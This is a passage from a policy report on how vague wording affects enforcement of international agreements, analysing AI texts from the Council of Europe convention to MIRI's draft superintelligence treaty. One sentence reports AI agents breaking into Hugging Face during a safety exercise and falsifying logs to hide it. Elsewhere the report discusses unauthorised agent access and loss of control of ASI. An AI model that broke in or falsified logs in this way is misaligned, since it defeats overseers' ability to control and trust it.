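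That overall result is weak. All six main estimates have the same sign, but only this one is statistically significant by the usual test. With a stricter method of choosing control variables, this estimate fell to about 0.04°C and was no longer significant.

The difference between democracies and autocracies is clearer. On a democracy scale from 0 to 1, Tørstad and Wiborg's simplest estimates imply that an extra point of ambiguity lowers ambition by about 0.16°C for a country at 0.9 and barely changes it for a country at 0.1. They argue that voters, courts and campaigners in democracies punish governments for missing a target, so these governments promise less when they are unsure. The published version, *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges* (2024), also finds this caution mainly among democracies.

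They also surveyed 766 people in Germany, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who each chose twice between two imaginary climate agreements. Raising the likelihood that an agreement would meet its target from 20 to 50 per cent made people about 25 percentage points more likely to choose it. Doubling the promised cut from 20 to 40 per cent added only about 6 points. Yet the two changes have similar effects on the expected cut, raising it from 4 per cent to 10 and 8 per cent respectively. The respondents evidently cared about whether governments deliver, and not only about the expected cut. The sample was not representative of the five countries, none of which is an autocracy.

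Tørstad and Wiborg conclude that unclear pledges need not undermine compliance, since modest targets are easier to meet. *The Ambition Trap* supports part of this reasoning, finding that more ambitious climate pledges are less likely to be implemented. But Tørstad and Wiborg did not measure compliance, which they say should be done once the data exist. They also admit that they could not tell how much of the ambiguity was deliberate and that an omitted factor may bias their estimates. For example, a poorly staffed ministry might produce a pledge that is both unclear and modest. The estimates account for national income, but that is an imperfect measure of how well a government works.

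This evidence concerns an agreement under which states set their own duties and the committee cannot punish them. It suggests that unclear duties can lead states to promise less as well as do less. It is little help in predicting how states would respond to an unclear penalty, because they could not protect themselves from the penalty by choosing a lower target.

### How governments use the room in trade rules

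The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, lets members take "appropriate measures" against the "abuse" of patents but defines neither term. Trade scholars often call this constructive ambiguity, though strictly the terms are vague, not ambiguous. They became important during the AIDS crisis, when governments wanted to issue compulsory licences, which allow others to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2000, only about one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa could get drugs to treat it, and early in 2001 the two most commonly prescribed cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year.

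Argentina and Brazil each defined patent abuse in its own law. Argentina's definition covered anti-competitive practices, while Brazil's also covered owners who left a patent unused. The United States challenged both laws in June 2000, but the parties settled before any panel ruled.

A statistical study of patent laws in WTO member countries measured how quickly each country used this freedom between 2000 and 2012 by writing specific grounds for compulsory licences into its law. Democracies where few patients had access to HIV drugs tended to add a public-interest ground earlier. Countries that relied more on foreign companies for the drugs tended to add a ground covering unused patents earlier. The study controlled for population, income and research spending.

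The speed of legislation only indirectly measures how governments use a vague rule, and it does not show whether they broke the agreement. The starting date is also awkward, since Argentina and Brazil had already changed their laws in 1996. Still, the treaty text was the same for every member, so the differences between countries must have come from their circumstances. This shows that a drafter can partly predict who will stretch a vague term.

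The disputes also suggest that vague wording can do damage even when a court has the authority to interpret it. Governments seldom took patent disputes as far as a WTO panel ruling, since an exact definition might have been unacceptable to both sides. A drafter should check whether the parties would want a ruling before counting on a tribunal to clarify a clause.

Researchers estimating the losses from ambiguity must also identify who bears them. In 2001, WTO members declared that the TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property should not prevent measures to protect public health. The vague wording took some protection away from patent owners but gave patients access to medicine. A researcher who counted every health measure that relied on this wording as noncompliance would miss the benefit to patients.

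### Penalties left out of treaties

None of these studies examines penalty clauses. The best general evidence on how often treaties have them comes from Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who analysed a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the UN on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling matters because well-known treaties are not typical. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, she reports that just over half the agreements provide for monitoring. Almost half of those on economics and human rights have formal punishment provisions, but the share is much lower for the environment and security. These provisions usually delegate punishment to an existing international organisation.

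Precise duties and written penalties do not always go together. The average economic agreement is far more precise than the average human rights agreement, although both include formal punishments about equally often. A single score for a treaty's "clarity" would hide this difference.

Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, ask whether human rights agreements are imprecise because they are meaningless or because states made a rational choice. The "dummy" is a yes-or-no variable for whether an agreement concerns human rights. If it no longer predicts imprecision once the statistical model includes the problem that states were trying to solve, then that problem, rather than the subject, explains the imprecision. This is another way to handle selection, but it depends on how well the researcher can measure the problem.

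Silence about punishment is especially hard to interpret. Koremenos (2011) asks why states left punishment out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but described it in great detail in the coffee agreements of the 1960s. She argues that states may omit important provisions by design and rely on informal punishment. A chapter of *The Continent of International Law* (2016) tests her theory of punishment on the whole sample.

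If she is right, a researcher who codes a treaty with no written penalty as unenforced will sometimes be wrong. When powerful members are ready to punish a violator anyway, the chance of a response (*r* in the deterrence condition) can still be high. Omitting the penalty then does little to weaken deterrence, at least while those members stay interested. Her sample bears more directly on enforcement clauses than any other evidence here, but the figures describe what states write and do not show whether a written penalty would have changed anyone's behaviour.

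### Surveys about empty threats

A survey experiment avoids the selection problem because the researcher randomly assigns the wording each person reads. In an experiment published in 2007 by the political scientist Michael Tomz, Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he promised to push the invaders back but then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. Political scientists call this kind of penalty an *audience cost*. It can make a threat more credible because foreign governments know that the leader would face disapproval at home for abandoning it.

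To measure the effect of vague wording, a researcher would add a group that reads a vaguer threat, such as the "serious consequences" of Resolution 1441. If backing down from that threat lowered the president's approval by only 6 points, vague wording would have reduced the loss by 10 points. It would also have given the invader less reason to believe him. Tomz found that approval fell more when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by moving forces. This makes it plausible that approval would fall less after a weaker statement, but Tomz varied how far the president had gone, not how clearly he spoke.

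Such a survey needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between responses to a clear threat and a vague one. A survey a tenth of that size might well miss a real difference.

These surveys differ from a treaty clause in several ways. Respondents react to a short invented story with nothing at stake for themselves. The speaker is a single president, whereas a treaty promise binds many governments, which can blame each other for doing nothing. An enforcement clause may also have no domestic audience, because few voters know what their country has promised to do about another country's chemical stocks.

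### Games with an uncertain threshold

Economists have used laboratory games to study what happens when people must act together to avoid a disaster but do not know exactly how much they must do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put students into groups of ten and let each student contribute to a common effort. If the group contributed fewer than 150 units, every player lost €15. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, and the players learned it only after contributing. Other groups knew the threshold but were unsure how large the loss would be.

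Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

Suppose one more unit costs the player who gives it €1. If the group has reached 149 units and needs 150, that unit saves the player €15, so it is worth giving. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same unit reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only 15 cents to the player. It is worth €1.50 to the whole group, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave more, but each player does better by holding back.

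The uncertainty does not have to disappear entirely. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *w* units, one more unit is worth €15 divided by *w*, which exceeds its €1 cost when *w* is below 15. In another experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that groups could cooperate again once it was small enough.

An unclear trigger in a treaty resembles the uncertain threshold in the games. If the chemical treaty punishes only a "serious" excess, each state may go slightly above 100 tonnes, hoping that its own addition will not matter. The games suggest that a drafter should worry more about an unclear trigger than about an unclear size of penalty, as long as the penalty is sure to hurt. Defining "serious" as somewhere between 110 and 120 tonnes might provide most of the benefit of an exact figure.

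In the games, the disaster follows automatically, and nobody can veto it, dispute the evidence or excuse an ally. The main weakness of real enforcement clauses is that members can do all of these things. The games are therefore a much better guide to clauses with an automatic response than to clauses that require members to vote first. The disaster also hits the whole group, whereas most treaty penalties fall on a single violator.

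### Where the findings agree and clash

Across the field studies, governments respond differently to unclear wording, depending on what they want. The average effect across all states can therefore be close to zero even when some governments change their behaviour a great deal.

The findings on democracies seem to conflict. Democracies with unclear climate pledges were cautious, but in the trade study they were quicker to use vague rules for their own purposes. Under the Paris Principles, it was authoritarian states that exploited soft wording. These results are easier to reconcile if democratic governments do what their voters will reward, since voters wanted climate promises kept and also wanted cheaper drugs. Before trusting democracies with a loose clause, a drafter should therefore consider what their voters would gain from a breach.

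A more serious disagreement concerns compliance. Tørstad and Wiborg think that unclear commitments may do little harm to compliance, while Linos and Pegram find that flexible wording may achieve nothing. They differ partly because governments could lower their own targets under the Paris Agreement, whereas the Paris Principles gave every country the same standard. A shared cap with a shared penalty is more like the Principles in this respect, so it seems safer to rely on Linos and Pegram's warning, although their subject is further from arms or chemicals than climate is.

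No figure from these studies applies directly to a penalty clause. The 19-point gap in the Paris Principles is the best available estimate of the effect of firm wording, but it measures the adoption of safeguards, not obedience under threat. Anyone who uses it should also try values well above and below it.

### Evidence to ask for

When someone claims that a clause is too vague to work, or that its vagueness does no harm, a drafter can ask:

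- Does the evidence measure what states did, or only whether somebody found them in breach?
- Were the clear and unclear provisions equally demanding, and how does the researcher know?
- Which part was unclear: the duty, the trigger, the person who decides or the response?
- Does the study count the states that refused to join, and those that joined but promised less?
- What did the governments with the most to gain from a breach do?
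- How large is the effect, and does it survive a different way of measuring ambiguity?

A drafter can also run a small test before the text is final. The drafter gives officials from several governments the same case, such as a member found with 130 tonnes, and randomly assigns each official the clear or the unclear clause. Each official then says privately how likely the other parties are to respond. The average answer for each clause estimates *r*, and widely scattered answers mean that governments would be relying on different expectations. With 30 officials in each group whose answers typically vary by 20 percentage points, the test will reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

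## Judging the enforcement wording of existing AI agreements

None of the main international texts on AI sets a penalty for a state that breaks it. Only one, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is a treaty, and it has not yet entered into force. The others are declarations, announcements by leaders, and voluntary promises by companies. The table compares them on the five questions. It includes the White House accord of September 2026 only for comparison, because it is voluntary and binds no state.

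| Text | Who decides? | By what standard? | What response? | Duty or permission? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None | None | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Duty to seek a settlement | None |
| Summit declarations (2023–26) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Each company | Thresholds the company sets | In the extreme, not developing or deploying a model | Voluntary promise | Thresholds by February 2025; none for the response |
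| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | None | "Incidents", undefined | Communication | Not specified | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | None | "Major" operations, undefined | None | None | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | A committee of each company's board, with an outside auditor | Minimum standards inside each company | None | Voluntary promise | First dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |

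### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a treaty on artificial intelligence, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights are violated, and set up at least one national body to oversee compliance.

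Much of the treaty's openness is in its rules on scope. The treaty does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's main chapters to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later.

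*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, records three declarations on how parties will cover companies. Norway will apply the treaty's main chapters to them, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will rely on its own AI Act for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems. That list omits developing them, so a company still building a dangerous model might fall outside the treaty unless its tests could interfere with human rights.

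Another provision requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. A government meets this duty by making the assessment, whatever it concludes.

Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but it has no power to find a party in breach. Suspending the treaty under the Vienna Convention would do little to enforce it, because the treaty protects people from their own governments. If one party's police misused facial recognition, the other parties could not put pressure on it by withdrawing protection from their own residents.

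The same wording therefore has more force in some countries than in others. Someone in Norway could take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights if the misuse also violated the older European Convention on Human Rights. Canada, Japan and the United States have all signed the AI treaty, but people there could not take a complaint to that court.

The choice over private companies was certainly deliberate. An early draft from 2023 covered both public and private actors. The United States and some other non-European governments wanted each state to decide whether to include companies. The European Commission resisted, and the final text is a compromise. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, objected in March 2024 that the provisions were so general and declarative that states would apply them differently.

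The evidence is weaker for the missing power to find a breach. But the negotiators knew that the Council of Europe's treaties on human trafficking and on violence against women both have independent expert groups that visit countries and report on them, and they did not use this model.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified it in May, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the convention still needs all three member-state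 ratifications. If the last required ratification arrived in mid-January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May 2027, and the first reports would be due by May 2029, five years after its adoption.

### The summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) quotes its statement that many AI risks are "best addressed through international cooperation" and notes that governments had so far concentrated on defining risks and setting voluntary standards. The declaration imposes no duty that a state could breach. Without public drafts, it is hard to prove that anyone proposed such a duty, but the governments presumably knew that some countries would not have signed a declaration with a penalty clause.

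The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced something closer to a deferral clause. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The signatories set a subject and a rough date, but they did not specify who would decide, by what voting rule, or what would apply by default.

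The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his speech there, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. A stricter text might have satisfied Britain, but it would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

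More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration presents its initiatives as voluntary. The head of the American delegation said at the summit that his country rejected global governance of AI, so endorsing the declaration evidently did not conflict with that position.

Governments kept some of the promises they made at these meetings. At Bletchley they commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, and experts published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Several countries also created institutes to test AI models. These promises required governments to pay for research and meet again, whereas a shared threshold would have committed them to a view on when a model is too dangerous.

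### What companies promised at Seoul

At the same Seoul summit, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

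The commitments are the only text in the table with both a trigger and a substantial response. But each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model, and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The text suggests that companies consult their home governments on thresholds only "as appropriate".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. The commitments provided no consequence for the other eight.

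A published threshold can still be vague. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 treats a model as high-risk if, among other things, it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Competition is the pressure most likely to make a company lower its standards, so this exception applies when the commitment matters most. It may still be better than a silent breach, because outsiders learn that the standard has changed.

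The companies' promises were voluntary and were left open by design. The text deferred the thresholds to a fixed date, and most signatories met it or came close. The governments at the same summit set themselves a similar task and did not complete it. The companies' task was easier because each could act without the others' agreement.

### The US–China channel and dialogue

President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold formal government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials met shortly before Xi's return visit in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

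On 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just artificial superintelligence. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

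One of the dialogue's two names could be read as covering all AI, and the other as covering only the most advanced systems. The difference has done no visible harm so far, because the US government uses its term as a synonym for AI. It could cause trouble if either government later wanted to exclude a subject.

The US-China communication channel for AI incidents has larger gaps. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

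Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

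The choice of trigger would have mattered in the summer of 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to notify Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have, since nobody reported harm on the scale it requires. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may not learn of the incidents it is supposed to report.

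Part of this openness looks deliberate. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the private talks with Trump's public rejection of new rules. Leaders who don't want rules have good reason to avoid a trigger that obliges them to act. The missing practical details, such as who answers a message, may just be unfinished.

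### What followed by November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue, an opening date for the channel, or a threshold for using it. They may still have met the deadline, because the September announcement promised an "exchange" without defining one, and either government could count the presidents' conversation as one.

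The two countries' cooperation on trade has been easier to check. In May, they also agreed to create a Board of Trade. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

One of the two new claims about AI from the Shenzhen meeting was Trump's statement on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Trump's statement has even less content than the usual deferral clause.

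On the same day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from one interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI system that chose a single target on its own during a battle would break the first rule but might comply with the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the further question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

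The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military operations. If Washington later accused China of breaking the rule, Beijing could reply that it had never made such a specific promise.

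In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House's written account of their meeting included no enforcement clause either, but it identified the decision that humans must make.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

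The accord originally had no dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists several that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By the end of January 2027, the companies "committed to having in place" minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. "Will aim to have" is much weaker than "committed to having in place" because, like "endeavour" in a treaty, it commits the companies only to making an effort.

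Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing these dates. The company also hires the auditor and helps write the terms on which the auditor's independence will depend. Still, the signatories added dates within ten weeks, and by January anyone will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor. The US–China channel had been public for about as long but had no opening date.

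The accord is a poor model for an agreement between states because no government has the kind of authority over another that the American government has over its companies. If the companies break a voluntary promise, the government can turn it into law with Congress's agreement. The government is also a large customer of several of them.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an agreement on international limits on AI by the end of 2026 and to ensure that these red lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its supporters include Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW during the early years of the dispute over Syria.

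With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement and do not appear close to one. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The deadline was always ambitious. Negotiators needed about two years for the Council of Europe convention, which has no penalties and is still not in force.

The call also does not specify who would find a breach, what would follow, or whether the agreement must be legally binding, although Fast Company South Africa (2025) described the proposed limits as binding. This is understandable, because a campaign needs wide support and has no duty to draft a treaty, but a government could endorse the call without accepting any particular penalty. A few separate limits already exist, including the EU's bans on certain uses of AI and the understanding on nuclear weapons. Proposed treaties to limit AI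 are much more detailed.

### Building habits or claiming commitments

Supporters of these texts argue that governments must get used to talking before they can accept harder terms. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case for the United States and China in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that the two countries need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks and builds some confidence.

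This defence has some historical support, since the 1985 ozone convention demanded little but led to limits on CFCs two years later. But the Biological Weapons Convention shows that stricter terms may never follow. Wasil and colleagues say it relies on consultation and voluntary information exchanges, with no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Half a century after the treaty opened for signature, its members still have no system for verifying compliance.

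Habits can also lapse when relations deteriorate. The New START nuclear treaty set up regular inspections and a commission for resolving disputes between the United States and Russia. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia last attended a session of the commission in October 2021, stopped inspections in August 2022, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could check the other as before. China and the United States have had a similar problem with the direct telephone link between their defence ministries. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

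The opposing criticism is that soft texts let governments take credit for commitments they have not made. Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, though no joint document recorded it. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, which helped organise the red lines campaign, made a related complaint about companies' own safety policies, which she said "fall short for real enforcement", according to The Verge. Linos and Pegram's research gives the criticism some support. They found that flexible recommendations worked no better than omitting the safeguard, although they studied human rights institutions rather than AI agreements.

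Neither side can show what governments would have done without these texts. Critics would need evidence that a stronger agreement was available and that the soft one displaced it. Trump's statements make it hard to believe that a stronger agreement was available to the United States and China in 2026. The criticism is more persuasive for the Seoul ministers, who had publicly set out to develop thresholds and then adopted new declarations without them.

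The habit argument is easier to test because habits leave evidence, such as the Bletchley process's scientific reports. The US–China channel has nothing comparable yet, but its drafters could change that without agreeing on penalties or on the definition of a serious incident. They could write, for example, "Each government shall name an office to receive messages at any hour, acknowledge every message within six hours, and test the channel monthly." A missed test would be an obvious breach. It would carry no penalty, but it would show the other government that it should not rely on the channel in a crisis.

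## Drafting enforcement for an agreement to limit advanced AI

Unlike the existing texts on AI, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, includes penalties up to and including military force. MIRI expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the draft as an illustration for negotiators and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

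The draft would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days, the parties would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

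### Disputes, force and withdrawal

Under Article XI, a party that suspects a breach notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can go to the Executive Council. The Council may require closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting alone, but they set no deadline for the Council.

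Article XII lets a party act alone when there is "credible evidence" that any state, including one outside the agreement, is working or about to work towards ASI in breach of the limits. The party may take "protective actions", such as sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips, or bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for changing the target's government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

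Article XV allows a party to withdraw with twelve months' notice on the usual ground that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Unusually, the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during those twelve months, and it remains subject to protective actions after it leaves.

| Question | Article XI: disputes | Article XII: protective actions | Article XV: withdrawal |
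|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Executive Council, by consensus | Any party, for itself | The withdrawing state |
| By what standard? | "A violation", with no standard of proof | "Credible evidence" | "Extraordinary events" |
| What response? | Monitoring, loss of hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation of force | "Necessary and proportionate" action, up to military strikes | Loss of large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
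| Duty or permission? | Permission | Permission | Duty |
| By when? | Five days for the accused; none for the Council | None | Within the twelve months' notice |

A government that leaves in order to build ASI has little reason to give up its chips first. The duty in Article XV may still serve as a warning, because chips still in place near the end of the notice period would be a clear sign of the government's intent. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger methods they left out, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

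### Why the draft mentions force openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit, but they give two reasons for stating it. Their agreement depends on deterrence, which they think works better when the incentives are clear. Stating the power explicitly also lets drafters limit it, for example by forbidding annexation.

The first reason is weaker for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the attackers relied on a treaty clause like Article XII, and neither target had nuclear weapons. These cases show that governments sometimes use force against a weaker state's weapons programme, but they are poor evidence that anyone would bomb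 a Chinese or American data centre because a treaty allowed it.

The second reason is stronger, but the draft's legal basis for force is doubtful. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The American negotiators of the Baruch Plan had a similar problem in 1946 and suggested widening the definition of "armed attack". The parties can promise not to retaliate against each other, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined.

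An online version of *Article XII*, on a website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, differs in small ways that could matter. In it, milder measures "shall" come before protective actions, while the other version has only "are preceded by", which leaves more room to argue that the order is optional. The online text also requires an action to stop once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is over and, two paragraphs later, once "ISIA" certifies it. These are apparently two names for one organisation. If negotiators adopted the text unchanged, an attacker could accept a certificate under one name and claim to be waiting for one under the other. This looks like carelessness, and a drafter could correct it without reopening any dispute.

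### What the draft leaves open

The draft does not define "credible evidence" or require anyone to check it before a party acts on it. But an accuser need not prove what the developer intended, because unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Without this presumption, the trigger would be almost useless, because the draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a system for that.

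"Necessary and proportionate" is more troublesome because "proportionate" has two plausible readings. The parties could justify almost any strike if they compare it with the danger that ASI poses to everyone, but very few if they compare it with the breach, such as a training run slightly over the limit. The word is therefore ambiguous as well as vague, although Scher and colleagues do not suggest that they intended the ambiguity.

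The Council's voting rule creates a larger gap. Its "proactive" decisions require consensus, but the draft doesn't define consensus or bar an accused member from voting. The United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a critical review of its own air strike. A strike must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, but an attacker on the Council could apparently veto that certification.

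Inspections of suspected secret sites also need consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the host must grant access within 24 hours once an inspection is approved, but it has a say in choosing the inspectors. Inspectors would already be at declared sites, so the power to veto an inspection protects undeclared sites, where a secret project is most likely to be. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own verification efforts and by giving both everything the technical body learns.

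Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories. They compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection arrangements to later agreements. The annexes have no deadline, but two other provisions discourage delay. Factories that the technical body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and owners must switch off chips if the body cannot adequately verify their use. By contrast, when the head of the technical body tightens the training limits in an emergency, the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either Council member can end it by doing nothing.

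### Whether fear of a race is enough

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an agreement not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) might need little enforcement. Supporters of an American race to ASI assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. The paper accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that a race is dangerous even for the leader. Rivals might attack the leader's project, the leader might lose control of its ASI, and the few people in control of the ASI could overturn the country's political system. Each government should then prefer that nobody builds ASI, and would build it only if it expected others to do so.

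Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9. Even poor verification might provide that much confidence.

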